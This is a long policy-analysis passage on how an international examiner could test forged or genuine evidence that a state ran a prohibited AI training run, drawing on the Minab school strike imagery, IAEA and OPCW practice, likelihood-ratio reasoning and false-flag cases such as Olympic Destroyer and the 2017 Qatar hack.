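By 2026 Araghchi was foreign minister, and this time others called his evidence fake. On February 28, the first day of the war, strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, most of them children. On March 2 Araghchi posted an aerial photograph of rows of newly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labeled it AI-generated. In India, a lawyer told a large audience that the photograph showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic.

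Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* explains how the Indian fact-checking site tested the picture. A reverse image search found Araghchi's post and a copy distributed by Reuters, but Reuters credited Iranian media, so its copy was not a second source. The Iranian embassy in India had posted four photographs of the same burial ground, and Alt News matched one of them to the Google Maps view of Minab's cemetery. This was the most important step, because Google had recorded the cemetery's layout independently of the Iranian government.

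An older map can't show that the graves were new, but other evidence helps with that. The Associated Press verified state television footage of dozens of fresh graves, according to Oneindia. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) reports that researchers verified 14 videos and photographs of the strike and the rescue, and four more from funerals. AsiaOne's *The Iranian school struck in the war's earliest attacks* (2026) recounts that Associated Press reporters went to Minab in September and saw a section of the cemetery dedicated to the dead. None of this shows who fired the missiles. Separate Associated Press reporting found evidence that at least one American missile hit the school, but the US government had not directly accepted responsibility by then.

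A fake picture of the burials circulated alongside the real one. Full Fact found that the fake did not match the images released by Iranian state media, and a forensic expert judged it AI-generated. A guilty state can use one fake to discredit the rest of the evidence. Alimardani and Rigot describe a pro-Israel commentator who posted an AI-generated picture of bloodstained streets in Tehran, supposedly from Iran's killing of protesters that January. The killings were real, but the picture gave the Iranian government an excuse to dismiss genuine records of them. An accuser with strong evidence should therefore leave out any item whose source it can't trace, even if the item supports the accusation.

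False denials can also come with false technical evidence. During the same war, somebody published colored heatmaps that supposedly proved press photographs from Tehran were AI-generated. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of digital content, said the heatmaps themselves were probably AI-generated. Their legend read "Low / High / Map". The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* describes a bogus research institute that analyzed a New York Times photograph by testing a screenshot of an Instagram post, which made the result meaningless. Asking an AI system for a verdict is no safer. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the chatbot Grok kept misidentifying a genuine picture of the bombed school as an old one for hours. If an accused state submits a forensic report,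 the Examiner should repeat the test on the original file.

### What an innocent state can do

Both innocent and guilty states can say "this is a forgery", so the statement has almost no value as evidence. A response is informative only if a guilty state would lose more by giving it than an innocent one would.

| Response | What an innocent state gains | What a guilty state risks |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting inspectors within days | They see the chips, storage and staff before anyone could rearrange much | They may find checkpoints, missing chips or staff whose accounts conflict |
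| Answering a live challenge from the named chips | It shows that it still has them | It has to produce chips that it may have moved to a secret site |
| Releasing logs whose hashes it lodged earlier | It shows that it did not write them after the accusation | True logs reveal the run, and false ones may conflict with power records |
| Naming a specific defect in the file | The Examiner can check it | The objection may fail in public |

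Speed matters most for the inspection. The IAEA asked to visit a suspect building at Parchin in early 2012 but didn't get its samples until September 2015. By then Iran had done extensive work there, which the agency said had seriously undermined verification. Allowing an inspection after three years is therefore a much smaller concession than allowing one within three days.

A well-prepared violator could still pass several of these tests, for example by submitting false logs from the start or training at a site the accuser never named. Two or three responses that rely on different records are harder to prepare than one.

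*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) addresses whether it is fair to ask an objector to name a defect in evidence before the International Criminal Court. It proposes that the party offering a digital item should first explain where the item came from and how it was preserved. An opponent who wants a closer examination must then give a concrete reason, such as a contradiction in the item's history, and not just say that AI can fake videos. The judges would decide how much further checking the objection justifies. The opponent never has to prove that the item is false, and failing to give a reason does not make the item authentic.

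An Examiner could adopt this proposal almost unchanged, though the court has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection. Suppose the accused state says that a log is false because server 212 was out for repair on March 9. The Examiner can ask the repair company. If the server was running that day, the state has damaged its own credibility. If the objection is right, the Examiner still has to decide how much of the file it affects, since genuine documents contain mistakes and a guilty state will look for them.

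### Does refusing inspectors show guilt?

One could argue that a state that refuses inspection must have something to hide, because an innocent state could end the dispute by letting inspectors see the building.

The best reply is Daley's concern about espionage, since nearly every state has something to hide in its data centers. Ballistic missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, but one cluster of AI chips may serve a commercial laboratory, an intelligence agency and the military. Even a narrow set of records can be revealing, since the timing of jobs may show how quickly a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspecting state can also keep the data and analyze it years later with better AI. Daley argues that this creates a loop in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, and its rival, left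 with doubts, demands even more access.

Past cases show that a state that refuses or obstructs inspections may or may not be hiding a weapons program. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, which it said were military. It was hiding past plutonium production, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Iraq also spent years obstructing inspectors, and many governments took this as a sign of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have them.

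The reply is convincing against a demand for unlimited access, but much less so against a narrow one. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of guilty states and 60 percent of innocent ones would refuse to open a whole site to a rival's inspectors. A guilty state is then only one and a half times as likely to refuse as an innocent one. Now suppose that inspectors from a neutral country ask only to count the chips in one hall and compare twelve days of logs with the lodged hashes, on the accused state's own computers. If 80 percent of guilty states but only 10 percent of innocent ones would refuse this, a guilty state is eight times as likely to refuse as an innocent one.

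Nobody knows the real percentages, and it's unclear how narrow an inspection can be. Daley wants inspectors to be able to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state to be able to check what they collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

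The Examiner should therefore make the smallest request that could settle the accusation, and record exactly what the state refused. A refusal is hardly evidence of anything if the state has always kept foreigners out of its military data centers, but it needs an explanation if the state admitted visitors until the week of the accusation. The Examiner should also distinguish a state that refuses a visit but offers its logs, or proposes a different inspector, from one that rejects every way of checking. Even a flat refusal of a narrow request does not prove that the training run took place.

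### When the accuser hides its sources

An accuser who shows only a summary gives a guilty state an excellent excuse for a vague denial, because nobody can point to a defect in a log they haven't seen. An innocent state would have to answer just as vaguely, so the Examiner can't use the vagueness to tell whether the state is guilty. Dashti argues that judges should not fault an objection for being vague when the other side controls the material needed to make it precise. Under that rule, withholding the material weakens the accuser's case, which seems right, since only the accuser can disclose it.

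A state with genuine evidence can often support it without exposing a spy. The simplest way is to disclose a fact that others can check, such as a building, a date or a list of serial numbers. In 1993, before North Korea refused an inspection of two suspected waste sites, the United States let the IAEA show satellite images of them to its board in a closed meeting. The agency also had its own samples, which contradicted North Korea's account of how often it had separated plutonium. The board therefore did not have to rely on American intelligence alone, and it supported the request for an inspection.

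An accuser can also release part of a log in a way that prevents it from choosing only the convincing parts:

1. The accuser hashes each day of the log separately, adding a secret random number to each, and gives the Examiner all the hashes.
2. The Examiner picks several days at random.
3. The accuser releases those days and their random numbers, and the Examiner checks them against the hashes.
4. The accused state releases its own lodged records for the same days.

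If a forged log contradicts the genuine records on half of its days, checking three days at random will miss every contradiction about one time in eight, and checking six will miss every one about one time in 64. If the accused state still calls the log a forgery after seeing the accuser's entries, it can reasonably be expected to say what is wrong with them.

Even three days of entries may be enough for the accused state to identify the server or employee the log came from. The accuser could hash each field separately and withhold user names and server addresses, though every omission leaves less for the accused state to test. If the accuser considers any release too dangerous and lets only one expert read the log, the accused state can still say publicly that it was never allowed to see the evidence.

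## Combining the tests into a finding

An Examiner can check a company director's term of office in minutes, while rerunning even a small part of a training run can take days. The quick tests should come first, because the slow ones may not be worth running on a file that fails a quick one. The results will often conflict, so the Examiner also needs a way to weigh them and to tell governments how certain the answer is.

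### Which tests come first

Before testing anything, the Examiner should ask satellite companies, utilities, chip makers and banks to preserve their records for the alleged dates. This costs almost nothing and accuses nobody. The tests can then proceed in three rounds:

| Round | Tests | Help needed | What a failure permits | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, from a desk | Sums for FLOP, power and step times; orbits and shadows; image archives; company registers; software release dates | None | Questioning the accuser, and setting the item aside if there is no good answer | Asking companies and utilities for records |
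| Days | Original and new images; substation readings; serial numbers; flight and bank records; lodged hashes | Companies, utilities, banks | Rejecting the item and rechecking others from the same source | Asking the accused state for specific records or a narrow inspection |
| Weeks | Live challenges to chips; opened logs; lawful jobs repeated under observation; interviews | The accused state | Rejecting the accusation as written | Reporting how strongly the evidence supports it |

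Comparing leaked weights with public models takes computers rather than anyone's permission, so that work can start on the first day.

An operator can wipe checkpoints within hours, so an accusation about a recent run may justify an inspection before the earlier rounds are complete, even if some companies haven't answered yet. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. But the draft allows only 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, and a forger could use up that allowance with fake files that a few hours of desk review would have exposed.

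Bad tips do less harm where inspectors can go anywhere. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the US national laboratory PNNL, includes one with Jacques Baute, whose team exposed the forged Niger papers. He recalls that inspectors in Iraq, who had access at any time, visited many places with no link to nuclear work and counted finding nothing as a useful result. He saw mistaken visits as a bigger problem for special inspections elsewhere, which had come to seem almost off-limits.

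### From separate results to a probability

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. If a certain kind of log would turn up in 50 percent of true cases and 5 percent of false ones, its ratio is 10. The Examiner combines independent items by multiplying:

odds after = odds before × ratio of item 1 × ratio of item 2 × ratio of item 3

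Suppose the Examiner puts the chance of a violation at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, before reading the file. The file contains a log, an invoice and a telemetry export, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. If the three are independent, the odds become 1,000 to 19, a 98 percent chance. If one source supplied all three, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds become 10 to 19, a 34 percent chance.

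| Independent sources behind the three items | Combined ratio | Chance of violation, starting from 5% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 34% | 9% |
| Two | 100 | 84% | 50% |
| Three | 1,000 | 98% | 91% |

Nobody has measured such ratios for evidence of prohibited training, because nobody has judged a real case. The numbers are opinions, but writing them down shows which opinion the answer depends on. Here, two experts whose starting figures differ by a factor of five would still agree fairly well if both count three independent sources, but they will reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the number of sources.

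The possibility of forgery also limits how large a ratio can be. Even if an innocent data center would never produce a log of 60 days of prohibited training by accident, that does not justify a ratio in the millions, because a forger could produce the log. If one innocent state in 50 would face a forged log this good, the ratio cannot exceed 50, however detailed the log is.

Evidence in the accused state's favor has a ratio below 1. Suppose the substation supplied far less power than the alleged run needed, and that such a gap is 50 times more likely if the state is innocent than if it is guilty. That alone would lower the 98 percent to 51 percent.

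### Are the items independent?

To find the ratio of a second item, the Examiner should ask how much more likely the item is to appear if the accusation is true than if it is false, given that the first item already exists. If an analyst calculated a power chart from the chip log, the chart would exist whether or not the accusation was true, so its ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence.

The Examiner should trace each item back to whoever first recorded it, because agreement between items is weak evidence until their origins have been checked. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Jan and Perdue imagine officials watching several verification streams that all indicate an enemy has broken a ceasefire, when all the material may be fake.

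Shared mistakes are a good sign of a common origin. If the log and the invoice both misspell the building's name in the same way, one person probably wrote both or copied one from the other. Old information can also be presented as new. Baute says his team knew Iraq's program so well that they could tell when a defector's story only repeated information from 15 years earlier. Verifying an AI agreement would require similar background knowledge. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping information, modeled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. Krawec rates it as highly feasible because no government has to agree to it.

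Whether sources are independent also depends on who might have forged them. An outsider would have to invent a data center's job logs, telemetry and staff messages separately. An intruder with an administrator's password could alter all three, so they should count as one source if the suspected forger had that access. The utility's readings are on another network, so altering them would require a second break-in.

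Even a modest doubt about independence matters a great deal. Suppose each of the three items is certain to appear if the accusation is true and has a 10 percent chance of appearing if it is false. Suppose also that there is one chance in five that the items share a source. If the state is innocent, the chance of seeing all three is:

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0208

The combined ratio is 1 ÷ 0.0208, or about 48, which makes the chance of a violation 72 percent instead of 98 percent. The Examiner should therefore spend more effort on tracing sources than on refining the ratio of any single item.

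### Alarms that go off too often

Automated monitoring produces a stream of weak alarms instead of a few strong documents, and researchers have debated how much weight such alarms deserve. In Cankaya's 2026 design, the verifier picks random samples of the traffic whose hashes both sides hold, and AI programs screen them for prohibited work. Cankaya reasoned that a state that wants to cheat in secret must avoid being caught even once, so sampling would be enough to deter it.

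Some readers of the published draft objected that this works only if an alarm means cheating. If the screening programs often flag innocent work, a cheating state can hide its violations among the false alarms and wait for inspectors to learn to ignore anomalies. One reader added that better follow-up procedures would not solve this, because the detector's false alarm rate limits what any investigator can conclude.

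The draft had identified part of the problem. It proposed that the parties agree on steps for reaching a finding of either error or malice, but left the investigation itself for later. Another reader preferred cheap, coarse monitoring, where a result of "potentially training" would only prompt an inspection.

Critics of sampling are right that a single alarm is weak evidence of a violation. Suppose the programs screen a million records a day, never miss a violation and wrongly flag one innocent record in 10,000. If only one of the million records is a real violation, there will be about 100 false alarms for each true one, even though an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The case for sampling is much better if each alarm leads to a second check on separate evidence, such as power readings from the same hour. If that check wrongly confirmed 1 percent of false alarms, about one false alarm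 would remain alongside the true one, which would justify an inspection but not a finding of guilt.

### Four possible findings

The Examiner should judge each item first and then the accusation as a whole, using one of four findings:

| Finding | What the Examiner has established | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine and sufficient | The evidence is authentic, and together it shows a prohibited run | Logs match hashes lodged during the run, power readings agree, and inspectors find the checkpoints |
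| Genuine but insufficient | The evidence is authentic but also fits lawful work | Real images and meter readings of a busy 22 MW data center |
| Forged | Somebody fabricated or altered the evidence | The provider's original image lacks half the cooling units |
| Undetermined | The available tests can't decide | An invoice from a dissolved company with no surviving books |

Finding that evidence was forged does not establish that the state is innocent. If one of three independent items turns out to be forged, removing it lowers the chance of a violation from 98 percent to 84 percent. If all three came from one source that the Examiner no longer trusts, the chance returns to the original 5 percent. The Examiner may need to lower it further, because an accuser with good evidence has less reason to forge any. But an honest accuser may have accepted a fake from somebody else, and a guilty state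 could plant a fake to discredit the real evidence.

Consistency is equally weak evidence of authenticity, because a careful forger's records usually agree with each other just as genuine ones do. If 95 percent of genuine files and 60 percent of competent forgeries pass a consistency check, the likelihood ratio for passing is only about 1.6.

The evidence will often support only a finding of "undetermined", which may be enough for a forger who only wants to prolong a dispute. The Examiner can make that finding more useful by naming the missing record, who holds it, and a date to revisit the question.

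### Who decides, and how sure must they be?

Nuclear inspectors have long received accusations by one state against another. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) calls these a very small part of the agency's information and reports that some proved accurate and some were not credible. The staff compare them with their own measurements and other sources, and any follow-up begins with the state concerned. They also check for their own mistakes, such as a mislabeled or contaminated sample. According to IAEA (2009), the agency had told its board about all the outside information on Iran that it had corroborated and had the providers' permission to share with Iran.

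Information from third parties can have a large effect even when it is a small share of the total. Russia in Global Affairs argues that such information lay behind almost all the board's findings that a state had broken its obligations, and that the agency has no transparent way of handling it that member states trust. The criticism comes from a country with its own interests in these disputes, but both accounts could be true, because routine reports can make up most of an inspectorate's work while accusations from rival states start most of its serious cases.

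Baute was most troubled that the Niger papers had passed through many people in national governments before he saw them. He attributed this to analysts shaping their work to please superiors who expected proof of an Iraqi nuclear program. He recommends that analysts always examine a second scenario in which the information is flawed. An Examiner could give this job to a separate team that tries to show the file is forged and reports directly to whoever signs the finding.

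The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) separates the question of whether a violation occurred from the question of who committed it, and an AI inspectorate would face both. According to Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*, the OPCW's fact-finding mission determined whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who. A second team identified those responsible. In 2020 that team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this finding as the OPCW secretariat's first formal charge of its kind against a member state.

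The team used the same standard in 2021 for a chlorine attack on Saraqib, according to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021). The team combined interviews, samples, medical symptoms, satellite images and models of how the gas spread, according to Israel National News. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and it doesn't correspond to an agreed probability. It would be more suitable for deciding whether to inspect a site than whether to bomb it.

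The OPCW also checks the competence of its laboratories every year, and by February 2024 it had approved 26 of them in 21 countries to analyze environmental samples, according to OPCW (2024). Before 2013 these laboratories had never received an authentic sample. The parties to an AI agreement could prepare in the same way by sending laboratories a mixture of genuine and forged files each year without telling them which were which. The laboratories' mistakes would provide the measured likelihood ratios that an Examiner now lacks.

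Proposals for AI cover judgment in much less detail than sensors. Scher and Thiergart exclude enforcement and collective decisions from their study. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that researchers have little clarity about how to combine verification methods so that they cover each other's weak points. Daley argues that how much doubt to accept is a political choice that no instrument can make. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it, but leaves open who would be trusted to judge ambiguous evidence.

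The MIRI draft names a judge poorly suited to this purpose. In a dispute between the United States and China, both the accuser and the accused would have a veto on its council. The technical body would pass everything it receives to both governments, and each would reach its own conclusion. The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for an attack, but defines neither term. It would be safer for a panel from other countries to publish the technical finding, with its probability and reasons, before the council voted on a response. Either government could still ignore the panel, but it would have to do so openly.

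### Waiting while a real run finishes

The certainty a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. If it can put the costs of both possible mistakes on one scale, it should act when:

chance of violation > cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of waiting wrongly)

Suppose that letting a real run finish does 20 units of harm, inspecting an innocent site does 1, and bombing an innocent site does 180. The government should then inspect if the chance of a violation is above about 5 percent and bomb only if it is above 90 percent. The file with three items from one source gave a 34 percent chance, which is high enough to justify an inspection but far too low to justify bombing.

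The answer changes for a government that believes one run could lead to human extinction. If it puts the harm from waiting at 1,800 units, the threshold for a strike falls to 9 percent, and the same weak file meets it. A forger therefore has the best chance with the government that fears AI most. Such a government should consider how far the alleged run exceeds the MIRI draft's limit. Scher and colleagues set that limit at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with that much computation to be safe under current methods, which leaves a margin for progress. A run slightly above the limit would be a violation but probably not an emergency, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would be much harder to dismiss.

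The harm from waiting also depends on whether anyone can still stop the run. At the speeds the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, which is less than the 36 hours the accused state has to acknowledge a complaint. With 1,000 H100s, the run takes nearly 12 days. Allowing five days for an explanation and one for access would then leave time to intervene, if the accuser noticed the run at once and the council agreed immediately. Scher and colleagues chose these short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting alone.

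Daley points out that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. This supports faster inspections but weakens the case for a hurried strike. Bombing the data center would prevent more training there, but it would not recover the copies.

A temporary halt could protect against both mistakes. The draft already lets its technical body pause a declared run that shows worrying capabilities, and an agreement could extend this power to named chips in a disputed building. The operator would save a checkpoint and resume later if the accusation failed. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, idling 16,000 of them would cost about $770,000 a day. A rival might submit forged files just to impose that cost. The halt should therefore begin only after the file passes the desk tests, and it should expire within days unless new evidence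 arrives.

A strike has no such remedy. The draft requires the attacking state to publish its reasons and targets, but lets it wait until security permits, so outsiders might not be able to expose a forgery until after the attack.

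## Working out who made a forgery and why

Exposing a forgery does not identify the forger. The state that presented the file may have made it, or an ally, a seller of stolen documents or a faction in its own government may have deceived it. The United States got the Niger uranium papers from outside its government before passing them to the IAEA, so the discovery that they were fake did not show that any American had made them. If an Examiner tests only the file and then announces that the accuser forged it, the Examiner may be making a second false accusation.

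The forger's identity affects what should happen next. If the accuser made the forgery, everything else it has submitted needs retesting. If a third state made it to start a dispute, both the accuser and the accused are victims, and either may soon receive another fake.

### Tracing a file back to its maker

The Examiner starts with the list, made when the file arrived, of who obtained each item and from whom. The Examiner works backward through those people, asking each for their own copy, the date they got it and any changes they made. If an early copy of a log lacks the incriminating entries, somebody added them later. If the trail ends at a source the accuser won't name, the Examiner can report only the last confirmed holder.

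Next, the Examiner looks for the genuine material that the forger copied. Operators replace and rename servers, so a forged log that lists the servers as they were in one week of February probably came from someone who had seen a record from that week. If the operator had sent that record to only three organizations, the suspects are people at the operator or those organizations, and anyone who broke into their systems. Public material narrows the search much less. For example, anyone could have downloaded the Google Earth picture used to make the fake image of a bombed radar in Qatar.

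The forger's tools and working hours are weaker clues. Saved versions, messages and account logins may cluster between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. in one time zone and stop on one country's public holidays. But Beijing shares its time zone with Taipei, Singapore and Perth, and a forger can work at night or reset a computer's clock.

Asking who gains from a forgery can produce a list of suspects but isn't enough to identify the forger, since several governments may welcome the same quarrel. It can also mislead if the forger misjudged the forgery's effect and gained nothing.

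A forger who expects this investigation may plant clues that point to someone else. For each clue, the Examiner should ask how easily another party could have left it and whether it is consistent with the rest of the file. Investigators of a 2018 cyberattack had to make both checks.

### The malware at the Winter Olympics

On February 9, 2018, malicious software later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Olympic website went down, so people could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost their Wi-Fi. Security companies soon found clues to the author, but the clues pointed to several groups at once. Talos, a team of security researchers at the American company Cisco, reviewed them:

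| Clue in the malware | Group it suggested | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| A file name, and a routine that wiped only the start of large files | Lazarus, linked to North Korea | Both were already public |
| 18.5 percent of its code shared with a password-stealing tool | APT3, linked to China | The tool was based on a program anyone can download |
| A function for making encryption keys | APT10, linked to China | Somebody could have copied it, though no other group was known to use it |
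| Its methods of spreading and of passing on stolen passwords | The makers of the 2017 NotPetya malware | Other attackers could use the same methods |

A fifth clue looked much stronger. Microsoft's tools for building Windows programs usually add a short hidden list of the tools used, called a Rich header, to each program. Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component had exactly the same header as a known Lazarus program. SecurityWeek reports that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found the match in no other files in its database.

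Kaspersky then compared the header with the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and it had startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools and got a completely different header. Somebody must have copied the Lazarus header into the file.

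A second copy of the wiper supported this finding. Its time stamp gave a build time of 10:42 on the day of the attack, after the malware had struck hotels in Pyeongchang at about 9:00 GMT. The second copy's header appeared genuine, and it lacked the first version's 60-minute delay before shutting a computer down. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the false header.

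The header would have been nearly conclusive if nobody had a motive to frame North Korea. But if Lazarus would leave its usual header 90 percent of the time, and someone framing Lazarus would copy it 30 percent of the time, the header is only three times as likely to appear in a program Lazarus wrote as in one written to frame it. An Examiner should be similarly cautious about blaming a rival laboratory because its software settings appear in a forged training log, and should check whether the rest of the log could have come from that software.

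Kaspersky had exposed the fake within a month. One of its researchers told SBS that he was certain the fingerprint was false but did not know who was behind the hack. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* mentioned a tentative lead. The attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before. This was weak evidence because many other people used them too, though Kaspersky, a Russian company, had little reason to invent it.

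On October 15, 2020, 32 months after the attack, an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Fry and Rebo (2020), in *Summary*, identify their unit as Unit 74455. Russia had a motive, because its athletes could not compete under their own flag after a state-sponsored doping scheme. A statement quoted by SecureWorld attributes the attack to Sandworm, a different group from Sofacy, and says the attackers had tried to blame North Korea. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites a British government accusation against Russia from the same week. Britain and the United States share intelligence, so their findings may not be independent. The six officers lived in Russia and are unlikely to stand trial, so a court may never test the evidence.

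Talos warned in 2018 that secret intelligence might establish who was responsible, but that those who held it were the least likely to share it. It also noted that every wrong attribution helps the guilty party avoid blame. An Examiner who names the wrong forger would help the real one in the same way.

### The false quotations in Qatar

Governments may act on a forgery even when it is quickly exposed. On May 24, 2017, shortly after President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar's state news agency published remarks attributed to the emir, Sheikh Tamim. The remarks expressed support for Iran, Israel, Hezbollah and Hamas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* (2017). According to The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites*, Qatar's government said it sent out alerts within 45 minutes that hackers had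 planted the story. On June 5, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic ties with Qatar and began a blockade.

Qatar first blamed an "unknown entity". In June, CNN reported that American investigators suspected Russian hackers. On July 16, the Washington Post reported that the UAE had arranged the hack, citing unnamed US intelligence officials. According to BusinessLive's *UAE said to be behind hacking of Qatari websites* (2017), the officials said newly analyzed information showed that senior members of the UAE's government had discussed the plan on May 23, the day before the remarks appeared.

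DW reported that the UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country "had no role whatsoever", and that its minister Anwar Gargash told an audience in London that the story was not true. The two American accounts could both be right. WGBH's *United Arab Emirates Hacked Qatar, Sparking Gulf Crisis* (2017) notes that the officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the attack itself or paid somebody else to do it, and it could have paid Russian hackers. An Examiner should therefore treat who did the technical work and who ordered it as separate questions.

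The public evidence against the UAE is weaker than it looks because it comes from one Post report that two other sources repeat. Qatar's Government Communications Office said in *Qatar regrets the involvement of the UAE in the hacking of QNA* (2017) that the report "unequivocally proves" that the hacking took place. The Council on Foreign Relations, which lists the UAE as the suspected sponsor, also cites the Post. The report relied on unnamed officials, who may have been right, but outsiders could not check their claims.

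The new attribution did not end the blockade, which lasted until January 2021. The four governments had older complaints about Qatar's relations with Iran, its support for Islamist movements and its television network Al Jazeera, none of which depended on the quotations. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) includes the episode in a long history of false pretexts. In 1939, for example, SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message against Germany, which then invaded Poland. A government can use such a forgery without believing it, but an Examiner's finding might still persuade other countries not to join in.

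### The theory of catalytic war

A third party might also use a forgery to make two other states fight. Cold War strategists called a nuclear war started this way a catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst that starts a reaction between other substances and comes out unchanged.

The American strategist Herman Kahn described the idea in an essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), as the last of five ways a nuclear war might begin. In the usual version, the third, fourth or fifth most powerful country arranges for the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. But Kahn thought that country probably would not try, because the risk to itself would be so great. He also thought the United States and the Soviet Union would probably build slow-reacting systems, with many points at which somebody could stop before all-out war. Even so, he thought a determined and capable third party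 could succeed.

Kahn considered another version much more likely, in which a desperate country believes that only a larger war can save it. He imagined India losing a war to China and trying to get the United States to attack China and Russia. He also suggested defining catalytic war more broadly, to cover any country drawing larger powers into its conflict, and counted the First World War under that definition.

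Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that an accident or a third party's mischief cannot cause a war unless somebody decides to attack. The danger is greatest when each side thinks it must strike first or lose its weapons. If both can survive a surprise attack, each can take the time to investigate a suspicious event and knows that the other can too.

No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, and many scholars dismissed the idea as unworkable. Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that AI has made it more plausible. In a later article for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson imagines a state hiring hackers to make a fake video of a second state's commanders planning an attack, then leaking it into a third state's intelligence systems.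 Johnson's scenarios are fictional, so they show how such a plot might work but not how likely it is.

### Could a forged file set two AI rivals against each other?

Kahn's first objection is weaker for a fabricated training run, because a third state would need only a convincing file and a way to deliver it, not a nuclear weapon. Investigators might take years to identify the forger, as they did with Olympic Destroyer. A state that trades with both rivals would still have a lot to lose if the rivals went to war, but that risk might not deter a state that already expected to lose everything.

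His second objection depends on whether the rivals believe they can safely wait. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines a proposal for the United States and China to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It warns that one side might see the other stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. If it feared a breakthrough within days, it might attack rather than wait for better information. Its rival would know this and might attack first. The article also considers disinformation, but only from a state that wants to hide its progress, whereas a third party would exaggerate that progress.

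The forger needs the accuser to believe the file only until the accuser acts. Suppose a file alleges a run on 1,000 H100s that would reach the MIRI draft's limit in 11.7 days, and it arrives on the ninth day of the alleged run. The Examiner then has less than three days. That is enough for the desk tests but perhaps not for replies from the utility and the chip maker, and it is too short for work in the accused state, which would take weeks. The deadline depends entirely on the start date in the file, so the Examiner should test that date before working to the deadline.

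Existing suspicion makes the forger's job easier. If a government thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its rival is violating the agreement, a forged item with an apparent likelihood ratio of 10 raises that to 9 percent. If it already thinks the chance is 20 percent, the same item raises it to 71 percent. Two such items that seem independent raise it to 96 percent, which is above the 90 percent threshold in the earlier example of a government deciding whether to bomb a data center.

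However, the United States and China have their own satellites, spies and hackers, and would surely check before attacking a nuclear power. A 2016 incident offers some support for this view. The website AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defense minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defense ministry had time to say the report was fictitious before anyone did more than talk.

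Checking would probably stop a crude forgery, or one that arrived in a calm period. It is less reliable against a forged file about a real data center. Satellite images would confirm that the building exists, and analysts might take this as support for the invented training run. Governments also don't always act on their own checks. President Bush made the claim about African uranium to Congress despite the State Department's dissent. Johnson adds that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about a rival and may be less careful about working out who is responsible.

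### Slowing a provoked crisis

The accuser should notify the accused state privately before going public, because leaders find it hard to withdraw a public accusation. The accused state might point out within hours that the named building had no power that week. But private notice also gives a guilty state time to wipe its storage. The accuser can limit this risk by first having outside records preserved and the site watched.

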